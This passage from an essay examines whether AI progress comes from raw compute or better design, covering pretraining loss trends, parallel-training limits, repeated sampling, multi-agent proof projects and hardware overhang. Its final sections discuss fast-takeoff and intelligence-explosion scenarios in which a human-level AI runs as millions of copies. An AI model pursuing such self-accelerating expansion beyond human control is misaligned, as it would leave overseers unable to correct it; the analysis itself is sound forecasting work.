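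Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen in training. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and the Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as about four to ten in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

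Steady growth in compute can't explain such a change. In the calculation above, the second tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by less than the first, so a company that multiplied its compute by the same factor every year should see its loss fall more slowly each year. Suppose OpenAI's training compute had been growing fivefold a year, the general rate for frontier models, and that each doubling reduced loss by the same amount, which favors the compute explanation. Making loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone would then require growth of 5⁷, or about 78,000-fold, a year, and nobody has that much hardware. Either OpenAI's methods improved a great deal, or its compute had not been growing at the usual rate beforehand.

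The second possibility has considerable support. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that appeared around the time of the break, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then quickly used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

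Anthropic's figures give gw's account some support. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable. Still, the curve bent more sharply at OpenAI, which had stalled, than at Anthropic, which hadn't, as gw's account predicts.

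If gw is right, OpenAI had a small hardware overhang. Its computers could train a much better model before the company knew how to do it. This is an example of premise 3 at one company over two years, and the overhang ended when people found better methods, without anyone using brute force to make up for the bad ones.

The curve may have other explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that its shape came from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small. Another concern is that the figures don't account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Raschka wants the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from compute.

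### Progress that the loss does not measure

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives the same gap as one reason not to rely on loss alone.

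Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2026) points out that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which suggests that they adopted the same method at different times.

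A new training method started this progress, so design deserves the credit for the timing. But the method works by using compute, both in training and when the model is used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that came within a few months of each other: heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the new reasoning steps. The data can't separate their effects. This looks much like the history of the transformer, a fairly simple idea that made a great deal of additional hardware useful.

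The capability indices have no matching bend in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall so quickly. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from METR that could explain this, which is that models also differ in how much they gain from additional output tokens, in effect from thinking for longer, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If so, loss and capability measure partly separate kinds of progress, and neither is enough on its own to determine how much compute contributed.

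The falling price of AI is clearer evidence for the role of better methods. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall. Cheaper hardware can't account for most of the yearly decline. Even if a dollar bought twice as much calculation every year, better models, better software and lower profit margins would still have to account for a more than sixfold fall each year.

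These are inference costs, though, and a model that is cheap to run often depends on one that was expensive to train. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Microsoft AI did not use distillation for MAI-Thinking-1 but acknowledged that it is a faster way to acquire abilities. A company that distils owes its low price partly to somebody else's enormous training run. Similarly, in Go, a heavy effort reached the goal first and cheaper methods followed.

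### Is scale enough?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that predicting text gives a system no real model of the physical world and no way to plan in it. He often pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model has through text. The psychologist Gary Marcus had long argued that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was a smaller improvement than many people had hoped, he took this as evidence that the gains from scaling were running out.

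Sutton's doubts were the most surprising, because so many people had used "The Bitter Lesson" to justify building larger language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said such models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He saw their dependence on human text as a way of building in human knowledge, which his essay had warned against. Two months later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that scaling up 100-fold would transform everything, and thought models generalise dramatically worse than people.

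Evidence from 2026 weighed against the claim that pretraining had stopped producing improvements. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than at any time in its published record. An OpenAI model also disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which a machine that could only repeat patterns from its training text would not have done. The conjecture is a famous old problem about which shapes count as spheres.

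But these results are weaker evidence against Sutskever's view, because he said that further progress would require research, not that it would stop. The best explanation of OpenAI's recovery is that two years of research succeeded. The success of reinforcement learning also partly supports Sutton's view, because the model learns from the consequences of its own attempts, even though it starts as a network trained to imitate people.

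Evidence also supports Sutskever's complaint about generalisation. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. Progress continued at its old pace on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. People who became much better at programming would probably improve at unusual programming tasks too.

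Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that further reinforcement learning and similar work could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the critics could be correct about what pretraining lacks but wrong about how soon it will matter.

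The critics' arguments are partly compatible with the brute-force argument, because a crude system doesn't have to learn the way people do. Needing a million times as many examples as a child would be a reason to call a system crude. The criticism undermines premise 1 only if some necessary ability is unattainable at any scale people can afford, and AI systems have since gained several abilities that critics placed in that category.

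### Is a large language model a brute-force system?

Nobody could build a language model by exhaustive search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to continue a text by ten tokens, and Colossus 2 would need more than 10²¹ years to perform one operation on each. A model instead writes the tokens one at a time, calculating which are likely to come next.

Today's AI is trained by gradient descent, which calculates the direction of every adjustment, so it isn't the product of blind evolutionary search. The way companies improve their models is a little more like evolution. Microsoft AI describes its "simple scaling approach" to pretraining as repeated improvements to architecture and data, guided by experiment. Researchers try many variations on small models and keep the ones that score better, often without a theory of why they do. But because researchers choose which variations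 to try, they avoid most of the computation a blind search would need.

A language model fits the description of brute force well, in the sense of general learning at large scale. Nobody programs in grammar, chemistry or the rules of chess. The model learns all of them through the same procedure, which works better with more compute, and its builders can't read the result. Design also contributed, as Chinchilla and the transformer show, but most of that design is knowledge about learning and about running large computers. Someone with all of that knowledge still doesn't understand intelligence in the sense Yudkowsky meant in 2008. On that reading of premise 3, the crude system did arrive first.

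The usual description leaves out the training text, which contains an enormous amount of human thought. Natural selection never had such text, and Moravec could not have collected it in 1976, even with a machine a million times as fast as his PDP-10, because there was no web. So part of what looks like the power of hardware is accumulated human knowledge in a form machines can use, and adding hardware doesn't produce more of that knowledge. Patel and Han leave open whether text will run short and whether AI-written text can replace it.

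The remaining kind of brute force, running many attempts, is now part of training as well as use. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. But an untrained network producing random tokens would practically never write a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Pretraining makes success likely enough for repeated attempts to be useful.

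## How much is gained by running many processors in parallel?

A million processors running for an hour can do as many operations as one processor running for 114 years. The two are equal only if the work can be divided among processors, an assumption behind most of the comparisons so far. Looking for faces in a million photographs divides almost perfectly, because no photograph affects the answer for another. Calculating a planet's path step by step is hard to divide, because each position depends on the one before.

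### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 how much the indivisible part of a job matters. If a fraction *s* of the work has to run one step after another (serially), and the rest divides perfectly among *N* processors, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 5 per cent of it is serial. More processors shorten the 95 hours of parallel work but not the 5 hours of serial work.

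| Processors | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| Any number | More than 5 hours | Less than 20 |

Real machines usually do worse than this, because processors also spend time waiting for data and for each other. Deep Blue, for example, searched at a sixth of its chips' combined speed.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories gave the standard reply in 1988. People who get a bigger computer usually take on a bigger job, and the serial part of the job often hardly grows. In the same 100 hours, 1,000 processors could do the 5 hours of serial work and then 95,000 hours' worth of divisible work, in total 950 times as much as one processor could do. AI companies likewise buy more chips to train larger networks, and seldom to train existing ones faster.

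### Searching for a key

Exhaustive search divides among processors about as well as any job can. When processors look for a secret key by trying every possibility, each one tests its own share of the keys and needs to report only a success. Yet extra hardware adds little to the length of key that can be searched, because each additional bit doubles the number of keys. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so 1,000 times the hardware can search keys only about 10 bits longer in the same time.

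A machine that tries a trillion keys a second gets through every 56-bit key in 20 hours. A thousand such machines need about the same time for 66-bit keys. Modern encryption commonly uses 128-bit keys, and Colossus 2 would need almost five billion years to try them all, even if it could test each key with a single operation. Brute force fails here because the number of keys grows faster with key length than anyone can add machines. Amdahl's law isn't the cause, since the speed-up from adding machines is nearly perfect.

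### Splitting a training run

The steps of a training run have to happen in order, because each batch of text goes through a network that the previous batch has already adjusted. The layers within a step also have to run in order, since each layer works on the output of the previous one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the rest of the work:

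- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the network and a share of the batch. The groups then combine their proposed adjustments, so that all the copies stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single multiplication of two large tables, with each chip holding part of a layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism is for networks that send each token through only some of their parts, called experts, and it puts the experts on different chips.

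Each method has a drawback. With data parallelism, every copy of a trillion-parameter network must receive about two trillion numbers at each step. If a batch goes through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, only one stage is busy at a time, so each chip is idle for seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the idle time to 18 per cent, and a newer schedule removes nearly all of it by moving some of the calculation into the gaps.

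Splitting a multiplication among more chips also leaves each chip with smaller tables of numbers, and if the tables are too small, the chip sits idle while it waits for data. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To avoid this wait, it has to use each number many times, which requires tables with roughly 900 rows and columns. Builders can compensate for the smaller tables by using larger batches, but only up to a point.

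A batch is a sample of the training text, and the adjustment calculated from it is an estimate. Larger samples give better estimates, with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + *B*/*b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *B* is the batch size at which a step makes half the maximum possible progress. A step with a batch of 10*B* makes 91 per cent of the maximum progress, and one with a batch of 100*B* makes 99 per cent. The larger batch therefore takes ten times the calculation to make about 9 per cent more progress.

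*B* grows as the model improves, because the model's remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the largest useful batch grows as the sixth root of training compute. A run with 1,000 times the compute would then need about 32 times as much text, in batches only 3.2 times as large. It would therefore take ten times as many steps. To finish in the same three months, each step would have to take a tenth of the time, even though the network would be 32 times as large.

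Steps can't keep getting shorter. On one type of chip, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a multiplication, however small the tables. Allowing for delays between chips, they assume 9 microseconds. Their typical network has 100 blocks, each with two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so a step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At four million tokens a batch, the network could learn from 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The formula from the previous section (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

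Erdil and Schneider-Joseph round this limit to 10³¹ FLOP, and more chips of the same kind would not raise it. Efficiency starts to fall at a much smaller scale, about 10²⁸ FLOP, when data no longer reaches the chips fast enough to keep them busy. Beyond that point more chips still help, but 1,000 times as many would do only 100 to 180 times as much work. Specialised high-speed connections could delay the fall in efficiency until about 10³⁰ FLOP.

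Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of the lower limit of 10²⁸ and a twenty-thousandth of the upper limit of 10³¹. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach the lower limit less than two years after Grok 4 and the upper limit about six years after it. Colossus 2 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in three months at full speed, so under the 2024 assumptions, the largest data centre of 2026 is already about as big as a single three-month run can use efficiently. That estimate could be wrong by an order of magnitude or two, and faster connections would raise the limit.

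The limits also depend on how long builders are willing to wait. In these formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of its duration, so training for a year instead of three months would raise both limits 16-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could add at most two orders of magnitude. Going further would take methods that can use much larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers. This counts against premise 1, that hardware can substitute for understanding, because builders would need new ideas before they could use the additional hardware.

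Serial steps are a far worse problem for Shulman and Bostrom's replay of a billion years of evolution in one year. The computer would have to simulate each millisecond of an animal's life in a trillionth of a second, during which light travels 0.3 millimetres. A computer can simulate any number of animals side by side, but it can't start a generation before choosing the parents. If simulating a millisecond took one microsecond, which would be very fast for a machine with many chips, the replay would take a million years however many processors it used. Shorter lives and better tests would reduce the delay, but an engineer would have to design them.

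### Many attempts at one problem

Once a model exists, its owners can run many copies of it, and copies that work separately on the same problem don't need to communicate at all. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1 per cent, the 100 attempts in the earlier example have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance. If *p* is 0.01 per cent, it takes 10,000 attempts to reach a 63 per cent chance.

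An early study of this approach, *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues (2024), gave models up to 10,000 attempts at a problem. On a collection of real software bugs, one DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt.

If every fault had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The faults that remained were ones on which the model had little or no chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes the overall pattern to this variation in difficulty. The chance of failing every attempt at any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average improves much more slowly because a set of problems includes some that the model almost never solves. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean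 that the model has a 1 per cent chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one.

More attempts are also useless if nobody can tell which one succeeded. The software faults that Brown and colleagues used came with tests that a computer could run. For mathematics problems without an automatic check, they tried choosing the most common answer or having another model score the answers. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing right answers to more of the problems. Voting can fail completely. If a model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 per cent, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

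An imperfect check can accept more wrong answers than right ones when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the check accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. Harder problems therefore need a more reliable check.

Copies of one model can also be too alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game independently gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When researchers asked another group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

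Anthropic also compared separate agents with a team in a search for security flaws in software. The separate agents each examined an assigned part of the code, and together they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The team's 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent made the final decision on each finding. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. About half of these were outside the separate agents' assigned areas, and within those areas the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both approaches, so neither had come close to finding everything.

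### Teams of agents

A job too long for any single attempt must be divided among a team. The most impressive examples so far come from formal mathematics, where people or programs write a proof in a language such as Lean and a computer checks every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of agents running a Claude model wrote it in 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens, and the finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

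Their early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so that an agent can find something useful to prove next. It keeps statements and proofs in separate files. In formal mathematics, one agent can use a statement in a larger proof while another is still trying to prove it. Agents can therefore work on the steps of a long argument at the same time, which greatly reduces the serial part in Amdahl's formula. There is a risk that a statement may turn out to be false, and agents usually checked for this before anyone started on the proof.

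*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, which took 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. They used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the trials with 100 agents.

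The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but not all of the speedup came from having more agents. The second run also used a newer model, started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved, and produced only a third as many tokens. It had at least ten times as many agents but produced tokens only about three times as fast, so the average agent wrote much less per hour than in the first run.

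A cleaner measurement comes from *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used one model to prove the same theorem in group theory twice. Working on one piece at a time took 51.4 hours, and using up to ten agents at once took 12.3 hours, a speed-up of 4.2. If Amdahl's law accounted for the entire shortfall from a tenfold speed-up, about 15 per cent of the work would be serial, and adding agents could never raise the speed-up above 6.5. The longest-running agent worked for 7.6 hours, which implies a similar limit of 6.8 unless its task could be divided.

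More hardware can produce a faster result, but the owner pays for more computation overall. The ten agents used 46 per cent more tokens in total, probably in part because each new agent has to read the background again. In a separate test on 21 theorems, Nie and colleagues found that starting afresh for each theorem took 22 per cent more tokens than continuing in one session.

The largest project was the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines. The work exposed many small errors in the literature and 34 problems that were more notable. It also led to a new result in group theory, so the agents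 and staff did more than transcribe an existing proof.

### What people contributed

For the first Fermat proof, people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal, and only occasionally told the agents what to work on first. But the agents drew on a great deal of earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* lists Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, and 106 files adapted from two earlier projects. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof, explains that the agents also followed the argument in a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

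For the 1,000-agent run, people supplied 60 statements to prove and a one-sentence sketch of the proof, in addition to the 47 lemmas. Axiom's staff were more closely involved. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the plan they gave the agents at the start, and the project names 31 contributors. In all these cases, people already knew that the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it, so these projects are better evidence about completing a huge job than about finding a new idea.

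Checkable work suits a large team because the agents don't have to trust each other. If one agent in a thousand writes a valid proof of a lemma, Lean accepts it and rejects the failed attempts, and the other agents can build on the proof without reading it. But Lean can't check whether an intermediate statement means what its author intended. In one part of their project, Nie and colleagues had another agent review the translation of 14 sections from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and it sent 11 back at least once. A program can compare the final theorem's statement with an independently written one. A badly chosen lemma may waste a lot of work, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof of that theorem.

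Teams do much worse without such a check. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. As the teams grew, a smaller share of their changes made it into the finished program, and the drop was very steep for the older models. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by leaving each other's files alone. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, worked together and still got a high proportion of their changes accepted. All the teams' games were bad. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

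Other developers have had more success with a hierarchy. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that agents without assigned roles chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts. It then had one agent write a plan, another take responsibility for carrying it out, and a group of worker agents do the separate tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company has run hundreds of agents at once on a single project, and that they wrote more than a million lines of code.

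Dividing information among agents can also make a decision worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had some facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups did so in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, because agents kept decisive facts to themselves or gave way to the apparent consensus. Groups running the strongest model, Mythos 5, reached about 85 per cent. Much of the loss therefore comes from poor cooperation and may shrink as models improve.

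## Would a brute-force arrival lead to a fast takeoff?

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff depends on a hardware overhang, the spare computing power that builds up when software lags behind hardware. This dependence fits poorly with the rest of the brute-force argument, because a brute-force system arrives as soon as its builders have just enough hardware, which should leave them little to spare.

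Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explained the difference after giving a talk on it with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest computer its researchers can afford, and they can add copies only as fast as they can add machines. If the bottleneck is instead a rare insight, computers will keep improving until someone finds it, and the developers can then immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar case in 2012. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect AI to come early and take off fairly gradually, while pessimists should expect it to come late and take off sharply.

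By this reasoning, the sooner a crude system arrives after the hardware becomes available, the weaker the case for premise 4, a fast takeoff. The premise might still hold, because a neural network takes far less computing to run than to train, and because a better design could do much more than the crude system with the same machines.

### From one training run to a million copies

Neural networks take far more computation to train than to run. Sandberg assumed instead that a project just able to produce a human-level AI would be just able to run it. Passing one token through a network with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on that token takes about 6*N*, because calculating the corrections to the parameters takes another 4*N*. The network also has to train on trillions of tokens before even one copy is useful.

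Suppose a company trains a model on 3 × 10¹³ tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its cluster processes about 3.5 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes a third of the calculation, so once training ends, the same machines can produce

3 × (3 × 10¹³ tokens) / (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10⁷ tokens a second

At 10 tokens a second each, that is a million copies. The size of the network cancels out, so the number of copies depends only on how much text the model learned from, how long the training took and how fast each copy works. Yudkowsky and Soares also write, without the arithmetic, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that the end of training would free the hardware to run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs.

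This idealised calculation assumes that the chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training. Generation is less efficient because the chips have to read the network from memory for each token, and they avoid most of this slowdown only by serving many copies together. Each copy also needs memory for its intermediate results, and the 2*N* rule leaves out the extra calculation that long documents require. Even if these limits cut the cluster's speed by 90%, it would still run 100,000 copies.

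The calculation also assumes that every chip runs copies, leaving none for customers, experiments or the next training run. It counts 10 tokens a second as one worker. That is faster than people talk, and a copy can work day and night, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. A million copies would not do a million times the work of one, either. In the formal mathematics projects, ten agents finished only about four times as fast as one.

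How much hardware a training run frees depends on the kind of brute force used. With general learning at large scale, a cruder method leaves a larger overhang. If human-level AI took 1,000 times as much compute as the run in the example, and so about 32 times as much text, a cluster large enough to finish training in the same 100 days could then run 32 million copies of the system.

Blind evolutionary search would leave far more hardware for running the resulting AI. A computer able to perform Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year could run about 30 quadrillion brains at Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second each, or roughly four million for every person alive. If anyone could build such a machine, a hardware shortage would hardly slow the takeoff.

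The reply fails for a system that reaches human level by using a great deal of inference. If a weaker model matches a skilled person only by making a thousand attempts at every step, the compute that would have run the million copies can run only a thousand. Reasoning models already use a lot of inference, so the first human-level system may well need a lot of compute to run as well as to train.

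### Room for a better design

In the earlier invented example, builders who succeed with the crude method use all their hardware, so the first system has no overhang. If anyone can find the good design, a successor that uses it would need only a thousandth of that hardware, leaving a large overhang.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that this second overhang could be enormous. Its rough estimate is that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people. This compares Cotra's figure of about 10²⁴ FLOP for what a brain computes by adulthood with the 10²⁹ FLOP that a hypothetical future model would need to reach human level. Nobody had built such a model, so the factor of 100,000 is a conjecture rather than a measurement. If human-level AI took only as much compute as Grok 4, the gap would be a factor of 500.

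They also argue that the brain is far from the limit. According to the scaling laws for language models, a human-sized brain would use its computing power best if it learned from roughly 10,000 times more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. Energy use supports the same conclusion. A person runs on about 100 watts, so the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws as much power as more than nine million people.

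Room for improvement doesn't guarantee fast improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, released in 1959. It saved Xerox's engineers time, which presumably helped them design the next copier a little sooner, but this sort of feedback loop died out almost at once. For a loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the next generation's performance, and that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress jumps and then slows.

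Measurements from several areas of software suggest that doubling the effort has usually more than doubled performance. On this basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on similar evidence and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. He has a point about extrapolating from the past, since the measurements come from periods when people did the research and could also buy more computers.

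Even without a feedback loop, the number of copies would grow quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends would multiply the AI population by 25 each year, while the number of human researchers grows by less than 5 per cent.

None of this amounts to a fast takeoff, meaning one that lasts days to months. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main forecast is a century of technological progress in a decade, which is compatible with AI taking years to go far beyond human ability. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60 per cent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Whether that would produce a fast takeoff depends on how many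 years of ordinary progress separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it. The takeoff could last months if the gap is three years, but the compressed year would cover only part of a twenty-year gap.

### Would weaker systems use the hardware first?

One objection to a fast takeoff is that if large numbers of cheap copies are so useful, people will use them before AI reaches human level. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, associates this objection with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Developers could use speed, scale and copying to make up for a system's other weaknesses. They would then already be using these advantages when AI reached human level, so they would get no sudden gain from them at that point.

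The copies calculation supports the objection. Suppose compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. About 17 months before the human-level run, the company would have trained a network about a third as large on about a third as much text, using a tenth of the compute. The cluster that trained it could run more than 300,000 copies. So the company would have had these slightly weaker AIs working for over a year before the human-level one appeared, and they would already have found many of the easier improvements.

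Byrnes replies that people can't use this argument about every ingredient. If copying is easy, copying isn't what holds progress back, and the same goes for speed and scale. He argues that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove and keeps a system below superhuman level even after hundreds of person-years of work, while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't think of one.

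This is a serious challenge for the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind. A brute-force system, by assumption, is limited by hardware. It reaches human level only because people have bought enough chips, and it goes further only when they buy more or find a more efficient method. Improving the efficiency of a method that needs 1,000 times the brain's computing may take a long series of experiments with small gains.

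A better reply is that AI may speed up research suddenly when it crosses a threshold. An AI that can do 95 per cent of a research job still has to wait for people to do the rest, and by Amdahl's law even infinitely many copies can't finish the job more than 20 times as fast. That limit disappears when AI can do the last 5 per cent too. Many copies of a slightly weaker AI would therefore help much less than you'd expect from their number, and a small improvement in the model could make research much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares give the biological example of the change from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which was gradual by human standards but fast by evolutionary ones, and left other animals no time to adapt.

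How sharp the threshold is depends on how flexible the work is. If people can rearrange research so that AI does more of what it's good at, the limit will rise steadily. But if AI lacks one essential skill, such as choosing which results to believe, the limit may hold until a model acquires it.

### A new design that needs little hardware

Byrnes expects a very fast takeoff, but from a discovery about how intelligence works, which is almost the opposite of brute force. He thinks somebody will eventually find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", probably by working out how the brain learns. In his view, language models lack this core and so will never reach superintelligence, however much compute and engineering people put into them.

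Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which consists of around 100 million similar units, each with about six layers. The instructions for building a whole brain have to fit in the human genome, which isn't very large. Using this one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which it evolved to do. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

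His estimates for the new design are extreme:

| Question | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run one human-level AI | About one consumer gaming chip |
| Work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time to get from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Time until somebody builds it | Probably 5 to 25 years |

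For comparison, he says that the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years of research to cover the same range of ability.

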